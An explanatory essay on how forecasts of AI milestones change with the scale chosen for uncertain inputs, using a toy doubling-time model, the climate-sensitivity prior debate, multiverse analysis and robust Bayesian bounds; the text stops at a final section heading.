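# How AI forecasts depend on the scale chosen for uncertain inputs, and how that dependence should be reported

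## Why can the same ignorance give different forecasts?

A quantitative AI forecast uses estimates of the current state and pace of AI to calculate a date, or a spread of dates, for a future milestone, such as an AI that can do all the programming at a leading AI company or one that can do any office job. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, which publishes such forecasts, reviews several methods. Some forecasters estimate the computing power of the human brain and ask when AI training will match it. Some extrapolate the growth of AI companies' revenue. Others, including the AI Futures Project, extrapolate AI systems' scores on tests.

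*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes a model with three uncertain inputs, all concerning "uplift", the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that its excess over 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that full automation of coding would correspond to 20x. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings of 5 months each, or about 21 months from August 2026, which gives a forecast of May 2028.

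Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so forecasters usually give each one a prior, which is a probability distribution chosen before using the data at hand. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every input from its prior, calculates the resulting date, and repeats the process thousands of times. The resulting dates make up the forecast. The median is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone, and the 10th and 90th percentiles mark the early and late tails. Lifland's own August 2026 forecast for full automation of coding, which also included his judgment about matters outside the model, had a median of January 2030, a 10th percentile of June 2027, and a 90th percentile of October 2070.

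The other common way to report the result is as the probability that something happens by a given date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

### A model small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a milestone is N doublings away, where N is known, and each doubling takes D months. The time to the milestone is T = N × D. Let N be 8, which means growth by a factor of 256. If the growing quantity is an AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human), eight doublings would take it from one-hour tasks to tasks of about six working weeks.

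Let D lie between 3 and 12 months, with nothing further known. This range matches one given by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 7 months over six years, and described the trend as roughly right "at around 1-4 doublings per year", which is a doubling time of 3 to 12 months. METR gave the same trend both as a doubling time and as a rate. Later measurements point to the faster part of the range, so the toy model is an illustration, not a forecast.

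The milestone cannot arrive before 2 years (8 × 3 months) or after 8 years (8 × 12 months). The forecast between those limits depends on the parameterization, which is the way a quantity is written down. A forecaster who wants to express ignorance will spread probability evenly, but must choose a parameterization to spread it over. This parameterization is the scale of indifference, and three options look reasonable here.

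A forecast that is flat in the doubling time, D, gives every month between 3 and 12 the same probability. The median of D is 7.5 months, so the median time to the milestone is 8 × 7.5 = 60 months, or 5.0 years. For the milestone to arrive within 3 years, or 36 months, D must be at most 36 / 8 = 4.5 months. The values from 3 to 4.5 cover 1.5 of the 9 months in the range, so the probability is 17%.

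Suppose the distribution is flat in doublings per year, r = 12 / D, which runs from 1 to 4. The midpoint is 2.5 doublings a year, and eight doublings at that rate take 3.2 years. Arrival within 3 years requires a rate of at least 8 / 3, or 2.67. Rates from 2.67 to 4 cover 1.33 of the 3 units in the range, so the probability of arrival within 3 years is 44%.

A *log-uniform* distribution spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of D, so each doubling of D gets equal probability. Half falls between 3 and 6 months and half between 6 and 12 months. The median is 6 months, which gives a forecast of 48 months, or 4.0 years. The chance that D is at most 4.5 months is ln(4.5/3) / ln(12/3) = 0.405 / 1.386, or 29%.

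| Even spread over | Median D | Median T | 10th to 90th percentile of T | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 7.5 months | 5.0 years | 2.6 to 7.4 years | 17% |
| Logarithm of doubling time | 6.0 months | 4.0 years | 2.3 to 7.0 years | 29% |
| Doublings per year | 4.8 months | 3.2 years | 2.2 to 6.2 years | 44% |

The three forecasters have the same evidence and agree on the model, N and the limits of D. Yet one tells a government that the chance of arrival within 3 years is about one in six, and another says it is nearly one in two.

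In a Monte Carlo program, the forecasts differ because of the one line that converts a random number u between 0 and 1 into a value of the input. D = 3 + 9u gives the first row of the table, D = 3 × 4^u gives the second, and r = 1 + 3u gives the third. A programmer can easily write any of the three without noticing that they are choosing a scale.

### Why flat on one scale is not flat on another

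In general, if y = g(x) and g is one-to-one, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of y as the density of x times |dx/dy|. Density is probability per unit of length, and the factor |dx/dy| accounts for how much the change of scale stretches or squeezes the axis at each point. An interval of x has the same probability when it is expressed in terms of y, so if the interval becomes longer, its density falls.

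The prior that is flat in the doubling time has density 1/9 for every month. Since D = 12 / r, the factor |dD/dr| is 12 / r², and the density over the rate is (1/9) × (12 / r²) = 4 / (3r²). This density is 1.33 at one doubling a year and 0.083 at four, sixteen times lower. The prior gives 67% probability to rates between 1 and 2, 22% to rates between 2 and 3, and 11% to rates between 3 and 4. A forecaster who claims to know nothing about D within its range therefore gives two-to-one odds that the rate is below 2. The prior that is flat in the rate favors faster progress. It gives only a third of its probability to rates below 2, and its density over D is sixteen times higher at 3 months than at 12.

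Philosophers have known about this problem for more than a century. The principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921, gives equal probability to alternatives that one has no reason to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) has a standard counterexample, adapted from Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. What is the chance that a cube's side is at most half a foot? Indifference over side length gives 1/2, over face area 1/4, and over volume 1/8, although all three describe the same cubes.

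The toy model is one of a family of examples in which one quantity is the reciprocal of the other. Norton uses visible light as an example in *Problems for Probability*. The wavelength bands from 400 to 500 nanometres and from 600 to 700 are equally wide, so indifference over wavelength makes them equally likely. In frequency, the first band is about 150 terahertz wide and the second about 70, so indifference over frequency makes the first more than twice as likely. Keynes made the same point with specific volume and density, and Richard von Mises with the ratio of wine to water in a mixture.

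### Can a rule pick the scale?

The best-known candidate is the logarithmic scale. A log-uniform prior on the doubling time is also log-uniform on the rate, so a forecaster who uses it need not choose between the two. Harold Jeffreys recommended it for any quantity known to be positive. E. T. Jaynes later proposed the general principle that two problems in which a person has the same knowledge should get the same probabilities. By this principle, if changing units leaves a person's knowledge unchanged, the prior should keep the same form, as the log-uniform prior does for a positive scale quantity.

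The defence has limits. *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* asks why invariance under those transformations should count and invariance under others should not. A physics paper, *Analysis of multichannel measurements of rare processes with uncertain expected background* (2013), notes that a prior can be invariant under replacing a quantity with any of its powers, but that no prior is invariant under all transformations.

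Forecasters often describe progress by an annual growth factor, such as "5x per year". In the toy model, one to four doublings a year is a factor of 2 to 16. A prior that is flat in this factor has a median of 9x a year. It gives a median arrival time of 2.5 years and a 69% chance of arrival within 3 years, well outside the range of the table. Using a log scale does not remove the problem, because the forecast still depends on which quantity is logged. A log-uniform prior on the annual factor is the same as a flat prior on doublings per year and gives 3.2 years and 44%, while a log-uniform prior on the doubling time gives 4.0 years and 29%.

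Jeffreys also proposed a way to construct a prior that gives the same answer under every parameterization, which *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) presents as the classic remedy. The method derives the prior from the Fisher information, a measure of how much the data can reveal about the quantity at each of its possible values. To use it, a forecaster needs a statistical model that links the input to data, and someone who has guessed an input after talking to colleagues has no such model.

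Philosophers disagree about what to conclude. Critics of the principle of indifference say that it extracts information from ignorance. Its defenders reply that any unequal assignment would imply knowledge that nobody has, and some critics answer that a person in complete ignorance should give a range of probabilities or none at all. Norton accepts that beliefs should not favour one possibility without a reason, but thinks it is a mistake to express that absence of preference as equal probabilities. Joseph Bertrand, who published a geometrical puzzle of this kind with three competing answers, thought the question was badly posed. That verdict fits the toy model well, because "somewhere between 3 and 12 months, and I know no more" does not define a forecast until the speaker names a scale.

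### Why the choice matters so much for AI

In many sciences the choice of scale matters little, because with plenty of data the evidence outweighs any smooth prior, and people who started from different scales end up close together. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) notes that someone who knows little about a quantity knows just as little about its reciprocal and its logarithm, but that a uniform prior can still be a reasonable choice in many cases.

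The size of the effect depends mostly on the width of the range. For a range from a to b, the median of D is the arithmetic mean of the endpoints in the doubling-time version, the geometric mean in the logarithm version, and the harmonic mean in the rate version. The largest median is (a + b)² / 4ab times the smallest. For a range of 5 to 6 months, this ratio is 1.008, and the median arrival dates in the toy model differ by about 11 days. For a fourfold range such as 3 to 12 months, the ratio is 1.56, and for a tenfold range it is about 3.

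AI forecasts have wide ranges because they are based on little data. Even the doubling time of time horizons, one of the better-measured inputs, is still being revised. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's cut was one of several reasons his median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. Other inputs are based on much less data. The AI Futures Project describes the values in its model that lack empirical grounding as "intuitive guesses". A note published by METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), calls the assumptions behind its eight inputs "basically educated guesses".

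The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older model by the research organisation Epoch AI, has an input for how many times as much text human judges need as an ideal judge to tell a machine's writing from a person's. It puts the input's 15th percentile at 9.84 and its 85th at 290, based on an internal poll, and calls this input perhaps the most subjective of all. The midpoint of those two figures is about 150 on an ordinary scale and about 53 on a logarithmic one, which is close to the median that Epoch AI used.

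Such inputs also have no obvious scale. One input in the METR note is how easily gains in AI efficiency turn into automated research tasks. The note sets a range of 1.5 to 4.2 for the inverse of this ease, the slowness of automation. At the middle of that range, 2.85, efficiency must rise about 17-fold to lift automation from 50% to 73% of tasks. It would be just as natural to write the same range in terms of ease, and its middle would then correspond to a rise of about 9-fold.

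A prior with a peak, which many forecasters prefer to a flat one, still gives forecasts that depend on the scale. METR's note uses triangular priors, which rise in a straight line to a most likely value and then fall. If the triangle in the toy model peaks at the middle of the range on each scale, the medians remain 5.0 years on the doubling-time scale and 3.2 years on the rate scale, and the chances of arrival within 3 years spread further apart, to 6% and 40%. If the forecaster instead has evidence that puts the peak at a doubling time of 6 months on both scales, the medians are 4.5 and 3.5 years. The gap shrinks from 1.8 years to 1.0, and the choice of scale still causes all of it.

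Published models have many inputs with more than one plausible scale. Eight inputs with two plausible scales each give 256 versions of the same forecast, and the effects of the choices may add up or cancel. A reader who sees one median and one probability cannot tell which scales the model used or how much the forecast would change with others.

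## How is a forecast rerun on other scales, and what has the practice looked like in climate science?

A forecaster can show the effect of scale by rerunning the forecast with the same model and input range, changing only the scale on which the input is assumed to be uniformly distributed. For a single input, the procedure has four steps.

1. List the scales on which experts actually state the quantity. For the pace of AI progress these are months per doubling, doublings per year and the annual growth factor.
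2. Convert the range and leave its meaning alone. A range of 3 to 12 months becomes 1 to 4 doublings a year, or growth of 2x to 16x a year. An expert who had to supply a fresh range for each scale might give ranges that disagree, and the rerun would then mix two effects.
3. Draw the input evenly on each scale in turn, convert every draw back into the unit that the model uses, and run the model.
4. Report every headline number for every scale, side by side.

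The last step matters because changing the scale affects some headline numbers more than others. In the toy model, switching from doubling times to rates brings the 10th percentile forward by 0.4 years and the median by 1.8 years, and it multiplies the chance of arrival within 3 years by 2.7. A forecaster who reported only the 10th percentile would make the choice of scale seem to matter little.

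Step 3 doesn't require a new run if the forecaster kept the results of the old one. Suppose the old run drew D evenly between 3 and 12 months. Weighting each saved result in proportion to 1/D² gives the forecast for a flat prior on the rate, because that prior implies a density over D proportional to 1/D². The reweighting loses some precision, so 10,000 saved runs are only about as precise as 5,700 fresh ones. The loss is greater if the old run drew few samples from the region where the new prior puts most of its weight.

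### Which alternatives are fair?

The three priors in the toy model belong to a single family. Take a prior that is flat in D raised to some power λ, between limits a and b. The probability that D is at most d is then

(d^λ − a^λ) / (b^λ − a^λ).

With λ = 1 the prior is flat in the doubling time, and with λ = −1 it is flat in the rate. As λ approaches 0, the expression approaches ln(d/a) / ln(b/a), the result under a log-uniform prior. Values of λ between −1 and 1 give intermediate forecasts, and values outside that range give more extreme ones.

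| λ | Median D | Median T | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7 months | 5.8 years | 8% |
| 1 (flat in doubling time) | 7.5 months | 5.0 years | 17% |
| 0.5 | 6.8 months | 4.5 years | 22% |
| 0 (log-uniform) | 6.0 months | 4.0 years | 29% |
| −0.5 | 5.3 months | 3.6 years | 37% |
| −1 (flat in rate) | 4.8 months | 3.2 years | 44% |
| −2 | 4.1 months | 2.7 years | 59% |

Mathematically, λ can be as large or as negative as a forecaster likes. A very large λ puts nearly all the probability at 12 months and gives a forecast of 8 years, while a very negative one puts it at 3 months and gives 2 years. With no restriction on λ, the family therefore shows only that the milestone is between 2 and 8 years away, which was clear before anyone chose a prior.

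So the rerun needs a rule for which alternative scales to admit. A workable rule is that a scale is fair if someone reasons on it. Forecasters talk about doubling times and doublings per year, so λ = 1 and λ = −1 are both fair. Nobody has intuitions about squared months, so λ = 2 is not fair, and its row only shows the direction in which the forecast moves as λ changes. Mathematical simplicity matters little: the annual growth factor is not a power of D, and a prior flat in it gives results close to those for λ = −3, but it is fair because forecasters use it.

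The person applying the rule may have a stake in the answer. A forecaster who lists only the scales that leave the headline unchanged hasn't shown that the forecast is robust, and a critic can list only the scales that change it. One check is to translate each prior into the other units and ask whether the expert accepts the result. An expert who accepts a flat prior on the doubling time may object to the two-to-one odds it gives to slow rates. If so, the expert knew something about the rate that the flat prior misstated.

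Methodologists in psychology have debated the same point in data analysis. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) distinguish cases in which the options are equivalent in principle, cases in which some are better justified than others, and cases in which the researcher cannot tell. For the last, they advise separate analyses rather than one pooled set. Most inputs to AI forecasts fall into this third category. For example, nobody has shown whether uncertainty about a doubling time should be spread evenly over months. A forecaster who reports the results for each scale separately does not have to assume an answer.

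### When the choice matters less

Many forecasters state percentiles instead of limits, which removes part of the dependence on scale. The probability attached to a stated percentile is unchanged by any monotone rescaling, meaning any conversion that always rises or always falls. If an expert gives a 10% chance that D is below 4 months, the expert also gives a 10% chance that the rate is above 3 doublings a year, so the 10th percentile on one scale becomes the 90th on the other. The choice of scale still affects how the probability spreads between the stated points and beyond them.

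Suppose the toy forecaster keeps the range of 3 to 12 months for D and adds that its median is 6 months. Half the probability then lies between 3 and 6 months on every scale, and the median arrival time is always 4.0 years. The chance of arrival within 3 years still depends on how the probability is spread between 3 and 6 months. It is 25% if that half is flat in the doubling time, 29% if it is log-uniform and 33% if it is flat in the rate. Adding the median narrows the gap between scales from 27 percentage points to 8. If the expert had instead given the probability that D is below 4.5 months, which corresponds to arrival within 3 years, all three scales would give the same chance of arrival by then.

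The tails are harder to pin down, because two forecasters can match every percentile the expert stated and still disagree about them. Suppose 12 months is the 90th percentile of D rather than its upper limit. A forecaster who works in rates can spread the remaining 10% evenly between 1 doubling a year and the natural lower limit of 0, which is an infinite doubling time. This puts 1% of the total probability on rates below 0.1 doublings a year, where each doubling takes more than ten years and eight take more than 80. A forecaster who works in months has no natural upper limit. If that forecaster spreads the same 10% over 12 to 24 months, the latest possible arrival is after 16 years.

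When a model has several uncertain inputs, fixing the median of each one offers even less protection, because the median of the forecast still depends on the whole shape of each prior.

Data also shrink the gap. Suppose someone measures the doubling time, D, as 6 months, with a standard error of 0.3 on the natural-log scale, which gives a 68% interval of about 4.4 to 8.1 months. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability of that measurement for each possible value of D, and rescales the product to sum to 1.

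| Prior before the measurement | Median T, before and after | Chance within 3 years, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in doubling time | 5.0, then 4.3 years | 17%, then 10% |
| Log-uniform | 4.0, then 4.0 years | 29%, then 16% |
| Flat in rate | 3.2, then 3.7 years | 44%, then 24% |

The gap between the medians falls from 1.8 years to about 8 months because, on the log scale, a prior of power λ moves the centre of the estimate by roughly λ times the squared standard error. Halving the standard error therefore cuts the shift to a quarter. At a standard error of 0.3, the doubling-time and rate priors move the centre by 0.09, or about 9% in D, in opposite directions.

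The tail probabilities converge more slowly than the medians in relative terms. With a standard error of 0.15, the medians differ by only about 2 months, but the chance of arrival within 3 years is 1.9% under one prior and 3.9% under the other. For readers who care most about an early arrival, the choice of scale alone still changes the probability by a factor of about two.

### What happens with many inputs?

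An eight-input forecast has 256 versions if each input has two fair scales, and 6,561 if each has three. That is too many for a reader to take in, even when the model needs little enough compute to run them all.

For many models, two runs can replace the thousands needed to try every combination of scales. This works if the inputs are independent of one another and the arrival date moves in only one direction as each input rises, because within the power family a lower λ always shifts probability towards smaller values. The forecaster runs the model once with the scale for each input that favours early arrival, and once with the scales that favour late arrival. Every other combination gives a median, and a chance of arrival by any given date, between those of the two runs. Changing one scale at a time then shows which inputs account for the difference between the runs.

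Psychologists arrived at the full enumeration separately. In 2013 Durante, Rae and Griskevicius reported that women's religious and political attitudes shifted with fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Steegen et al. (2016) pointed out that turning the raw answers into a data set had required five choices, each with several reasonable options. They listed five ways to define high and low fertility, two ways to estimate the start of the next period, three ways to sort women into single and committed, three rules for irregular cycles and two for uncertain dates. These multiply to 180 combinations in the first study, of which 120 remain after inconsistent ones are removed. Steegen et al. took the options from earlier papers, mostly by Durante and her collaborators, so that the original team would have little reason to call them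 unreasonable. This is close to the rule that a scale is fair to use if someone reasons on it.

Steegen et al. then ran the same test on all 120 data sets, a procedure they call a *multiverse analysis*. The published result for religiosity in the first study had a p value of 0.012, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Only 7 of the 120 data sets fell below that threshold. In the second, larger study, 88 of 210 did. Much of the variation came from a questionnaire option that covered both dating and being "involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or a committed one. A clearer question would have cut the 120 versions to 40. Steegen et al. add that registering the analysis in advance would not have revealed this variation, because it fixes one combination of choices. Likewise, a forecaster who settles on a scale before running the model does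 not see how other scales would change the forecast.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed a related method in *Specification Curve*. The analyst identifies the specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, shows all the results in one graph so that readers can see which decisions matter, and then runs a joint statistical test across the whole set. Simonsohn et al. (2020) applied the method to three findings from two papers and found one robust, one weak and one not robust at all. Forecasters can use the same graph by sorting the reruns by median arrival date and marking under each one the scale used for every input. The joint test has no obvious counterpart in forecasting, because a forecast has no hypothesis of "no effect" to test against.

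Some multiverse analyses now include thousands to billions of models. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, one of the four people who introduced the multiverse in 2016, cite such analyses in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* and warn against taking them too seriously. Running more models has not settled arguments about whether an analysis is fair, because researchers can still disagree about which options to include. One team ran a specification curve on teenagers' use of digital technology and found only small links with well-being. A second team doubted some of the choices, ran its own curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative link between social media and well-being for girls.

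Averaging the results across scales hides how much they differ. An average over priors is legitimate, since a mixture of priors is itself a prior, and Steegen et al. call the mean of the p values a reasonable first step when all the options seem plausible. In the toy model, the average chance of arrival within 3 years over the three main scales is 30%. But a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the three versions gave 17%, 29% and 44% or all gave 30%, which is what the rerun was meant to show. The average also depends on which scales are included. Adding the 69% from the annual growth factor raises it to 40% without any new evidence about AI.

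Counting how often each result appears has the same fault. Rohrer and colleagues describe an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result to be the most likely. The frequencies reflect how many variants the analyst thought of, and many variants share most of their assumptions. Rohrer and colleagues also describe an alternative reading, in which every result from a justified variant counts as possible and none counts as more likely because it appears more often. They concede that researchers find this reading unattractive, since it rarely gives them a firm conclusion. Under this reading, a forecast rerun on three scales would be reported as, for example, "between 17% and 44%, depending on the scale", with the three figures beside it.

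### The dispute over climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have argued about this problem for two decades in estimating climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Sensitivity depends on the feedback parameter, which is the extra power that the Earth sends back to space for each degree of warming. A doubling of carbon dioxide traps roughly 4 extra watts per square metre, and warming continues until the outflow has risen by the same amount, so the sensitivity is about 4 divided by the feedback parameter. A parameter of 2 gives 2 °C of warming, a parameter of 1 gives 4 °C, and 0.4 gives 10 °C. Sensitivity corresponds to the doubling time in the toy model, and the feedback parameter corresponds to the rate.

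A flat prior on climate sensitivity is far from flat on the feedback parameter, and vice versa. A prior that is flat on sensitivity up to 20 °C makes the range from 10 to 20 °C five times as probable as the range from 2 to 4 °C, while a prior that is flat on the feedback parameter makes it one-fifth as probable. The odds under the two priors therefore differ by a factor of 25 before any evidence is considered.

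Evidence does little to reduce this dependence, at least at high climate sensitivities. Observations bear most directly on the feedback parameter, and a very high sensitivity corresponds to a parameter close to zero. Sensitivities of 10 °C and 20 °C differ by only 0.2 in the parameter, so noisy measurements barely distinguish them, and the probability of each depends mostly on the prior.

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) at one point approximates the evidence from the historical record of warming by a bell curve for the feedback parameter, centred on 1.07 with a standard deviation of 0.55. In a rough calculation that combines this curve with a trapped power of exactly 4 watts and an upper limit of 20 °C on sensitivity, a flat prior on the feedback parameter gives a 33% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5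 °C, while a flat prior on sensitivity gives 77%. Lowering the upper limit of the flat sensitivity prior to 10 °C reduces the 77% to 63%, so the choice of limit also has a large effect.

Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, made the issue central to the field by pointing out that any estimate of climate sensitivity from observations depends on how researchers treat the unknown properties of the climate system. David Frame and Myles Allen had presented the work at a 2004 workshop of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Lewis (2014), in *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, recounts that they noted that sensitivity studies could be recast as Bayesian calculations even if they had not been presented that way, so a study that never mentions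 a prior may still depend on one. Frame and colleagues also argued that a researcher who is ignorant about sensitivity, and wants to estimate it, should use a prior that is flat in sensitivity.

In a blog post, *comment on frame et al* (2006), the climate scientist James Annan praised Frame et al. for showing that different but natural descriptions of ignorance can give markedly different results, especially when the evidence is weak. But he and Julia Hargreaves later argued against the flat sensitivity prior in a paper whose abstract Curry (2011) reprints in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*. They said that most recent estimates gave more than a 5% chance to sensitivities above 6 °C, largely because of the flat prior, whose properties they called "unacceptable". With assumptions they considered reasonable, the 95% upper limit was close to 4 °C and well below 6 °C.

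The main disagreement is whether a flat prior on sensitivity expresses ignorance or a strong opinion. In the comments on *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), a post on Gelman's blog, one reader asked whether anyone, before running a model, really found 10 to 20 °C as plausible as 0 to 10 °C, and argued that the prior should reflect it if they didn't. Another held that basic knowledge of the greenhouse effect already excludes values above 10 °C. Defenders of the flat prior can answer that the alternative, a flat prior on the feedback parameter, also contains an opinion, because it makes high sensitivities, which would do the most damage, improbable from the start.

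The IPCC's fourth assessment, in 2007, judged that sensitivity was "likely" between 2 and 4.5 °C. In IPCC usage "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so up to a third of the probability could lie outside the range. Writing as a critic in a guest blog post, Lewis faults the report for using a prior that is flat in sensitivity and says that it relied on Frame and colleagues to justify this. He favours a third option, a prior that is flat in the quantities scientists observe, and reports that it gives a 95% upper bound less than half as high. His option shows that the argument was never only between two scales. The fifth assessment, in 2013, widened the likely range to 1.5 to 4.5 °C and judged values above 6 °C "very unlikely", meaning a probability below 10%. Verbal judgments like these let the panel avoid endorsing one prior, but readers can't tell from them how much of the range's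 width comes from the choice of prior.

Sherwood and colleagues, a team of 25 that included Annan and Hargreaves, published their calculation of climate sensitivity both ways. They combined evidence from the understanding of individual feedback processes such as those involving clouds, from the historical record, and from past climates such as the last ice age. They note that this evidence is not strong enough to make the prior irrelevant. Their baseline calculation put flat, independent priors on six feedbacks, which add up to the feedback parameter. They then repeated it with a prior that is flat in sensitivity from near 0 to 20 °C.

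| Result, in °C | Flat in feedback | Flat in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 66% range | 2.6 to 3.9 | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 2.3 to 4.7 | 2.4 to 5.7 |
| 66% range without the process evidence | 2.4 to 4.1 | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| 5th to 95th percentile without the process evidence | 2.0 to 5.2 | 2.3 to 6.9 |
| Median warming by late this century, high-emission scenario | 3.5 | 3.8 |

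With all the evidence included, the change of scale moves the lower end of the 66% range by 0.2 °C and the upper end by 0.6 °C. Sherwood and colleagues call this "encouragingly stable", which is true of the centre of the distribution, but the 95th percentile moves by 1 °C, or by 1.7 °C without the process evidence. They conclude that without the process evidence the upper tail depends strongly on the prior. Without that evidence, the flat sensitivity prior gives just under a 10% chance of values above 5.9 °C, close to the fifth assessment's estimate for values above 6 °C.

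They also compared the two priors on numbers that policymakers use. The last row of the table shows warming relative to about 1995 under a scenario they describe as a worst case for emissions. The 66% range is 3.0 to 4.2 °C on one prior and 3.2 to 4.8 °C on the other.

The flat prior on sensitivity was awkward to build because it leaves open how to distribute the total over the six feedbacks, a problem that other models with many inputs can share. Sherwood and colleagues first tried a prior that made each feedback probably tiny, but dropped it because it treated the best-understood feedbacks as very improbable. They settled on reweighting the baseline sample until sensitivity came out flat, the same method that avoids a rerun in the toy model. Under the resulting prior, the feedbacks offset one another, and each has a correlation of −0.83 with the sum of the other five. A scientist who learned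 something about ice would then have to revise their beliefs about clouds, though no physical evidence supports such a link. This is the strongest argument the team offers for its baseline. It is better than an appeal to ignorance because it rests on what the prior implies about things scientists understand.

Sherwood and colleagues kept the flat feedback prior as the baseline and explained why, without claiming to have settled which prior is right. They used the flat sensitivity prior as one of several tests of robustness. Their summary gives the baseline 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a wider range of 2.3 to 4.5 °C, which covers the results of the tests they thought plausible. The upper end of the wider range comes from the flat sensitivity prior. A reader who prefers that prior can find its results in the same table as the baseline.

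They also judged that the two priors span the reasonable options for broad priors. That judgment is sound for scales in the power family between λ = 1 and λ = −1. A log-uniform prior on sensitivity is in the middle of that family, so its results should fall between the two columns. Lewis's approach is outside the family because it derives the prior from how the observations depend on sensitivity. Researchers who follow such formal rules still object to priors chosen by judgment.

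The IPCC's sixth assessment, in 2021, narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity to 2.5 to 4 °C, mostly because of new evidence. The work of Sherwood and colleagues was a major influence on it. The historical record gave the strongest constraint at the low end, past cold climates gave the strongest at the high end, and process evidence tightened both. Researchers never agreed on priors, but the evidence made the choice matter less for the middle of the range. It still matters for the chance of very high warming. Climate modellers have also tested whole sets of priors instead of a short list of scales. For example, *Robust Bayesian uncertainty analysis of climate system properties* (2007) gives upper and lower probabilities that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C.

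## What do bounds over a whole class of priors add?

Rerunning a model on several scales tests only those scales. Many other priors also fit "between 3 and 12 months", and some of them give answers outside the 17% to 44% range of the toy model's three reruns. In robust Bayesian analysis, the forecaster specifies the whole class of priors compatible with what is known, then finds the lowest and highest answers that any of them gives. Climate modellers have used this approach to compute upper and lower probabilities of high climate sensitivity.

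Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors*, credits the statistician I. J. Good with first arguing that vague prior knowledge calls for a class of priors, and James Berger with reviving the idea in 1984. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes Berger's standard that an answer is good only if any reasonable model and prior would give roughly the same one.

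Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, describes two ways to interpret a class of priors. Some statisticians want every prior in the class to be one that a sensible person could hold. Others care only about the class as a whole and its upper and lower bounds, and do not mind if individual priors look absurd. The mathematics is much the same, but only the first group would object to a bound set by an absurd prior.

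### The contamination class

The best-known class starts from the forecaster's own prior and allows for some error in it. It contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where π₀ is the base prior, q is some other distribution (the "contamination"), and ε is the weight of the doubt. With a log-uniform base and ε = 0.2, the forecaster stands by the log-uniform prior for 80% of the probability and concedes that the other 20% could be anywhere between 3 and 12 months.

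Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied the range of the posterior probability of an event, meaning its probability after the data, for three kinds of contamination: any distribution at all, symmetric distributions with a single peak, and distributions that leave the whole prior with a single peak. The first kind has a closed formula, which Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, credit to Huber's work of 1973:

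upper bound = [(1 − ε)mP₀ + εs₁] / [(1 − ε)m + εs₁]

lower bound = (1 − ε)mP₀ / [(1 − ε)m + εs₂]

- P₀ is the posterior probability of the event under the base prior alone.
- m is the average likelihood under the base prior, so it measures how well that prior predicted the data.
- s₁ is the highest likelihood of any value for which the event happens.
- s₂ is the highest likelihood of any value for which it does not.

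The probability of the event is highest when all the contamination is on the value that fits the data best among those for which the event happens. It is lowest when all the contamination is on the best-fitting value among the rest. Spreading the contamination over several values can't give a more extreme probability, so finding the bounds only requires searching over single values instead of all distributions.

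Before any data, all the likelihood terms equal 1, so the bounds become (1 − ε)P₀ and (1 − ε)P₀ + ε. The log-uniform base gives P₀ = 0.292, so with ε = 0.2 the chance of arrival within 3 years lies between 0.8 × 0.292 = 23% and 23% + 20% = 43%.

The two flat priors give 17% and 44%, both outside these bounds, so a forecaster who reports the bounds has ruled out two priors that other forecasters hold. The class includes both only if ε is large enough that (1 − ε)π₀ is nowhere above either flat density. Relative to the log-uniform density, the prior flat in doubling time is lowest at 3 months and the prior flat in growth rate is lowest at 12 months, and the ratio is 0.462 in both cases. So ε must be at least 0.54, which gives bounds of 14% and 67%. Including the prior flat in the annual growth factor as well requires ε = 0.86 and gives bounds of 4% and 90%.

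The bounds also depend on the prior at the centre of the class. Contaminating the flat doubling-time prior by 20% gives 13% to 33%, while contaminating the flat rate prior by 20% gives 36% to 56%. These ranges do not overlap, so two forecasters could make the same allowance for error and publish intervals that look honest but contradict each other, because they chose different scales for the base prior.

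A forecaster can avoid choosing ε arbitrarily by working backwards from a conclusion. In the toy model, the chance of arrival within 3 years can reach one half only if ε is at least 0.29. A reader can then judge whether the log-uniform prior deserves more than 71% of the weight.

### Why a measurement can widen the bounds

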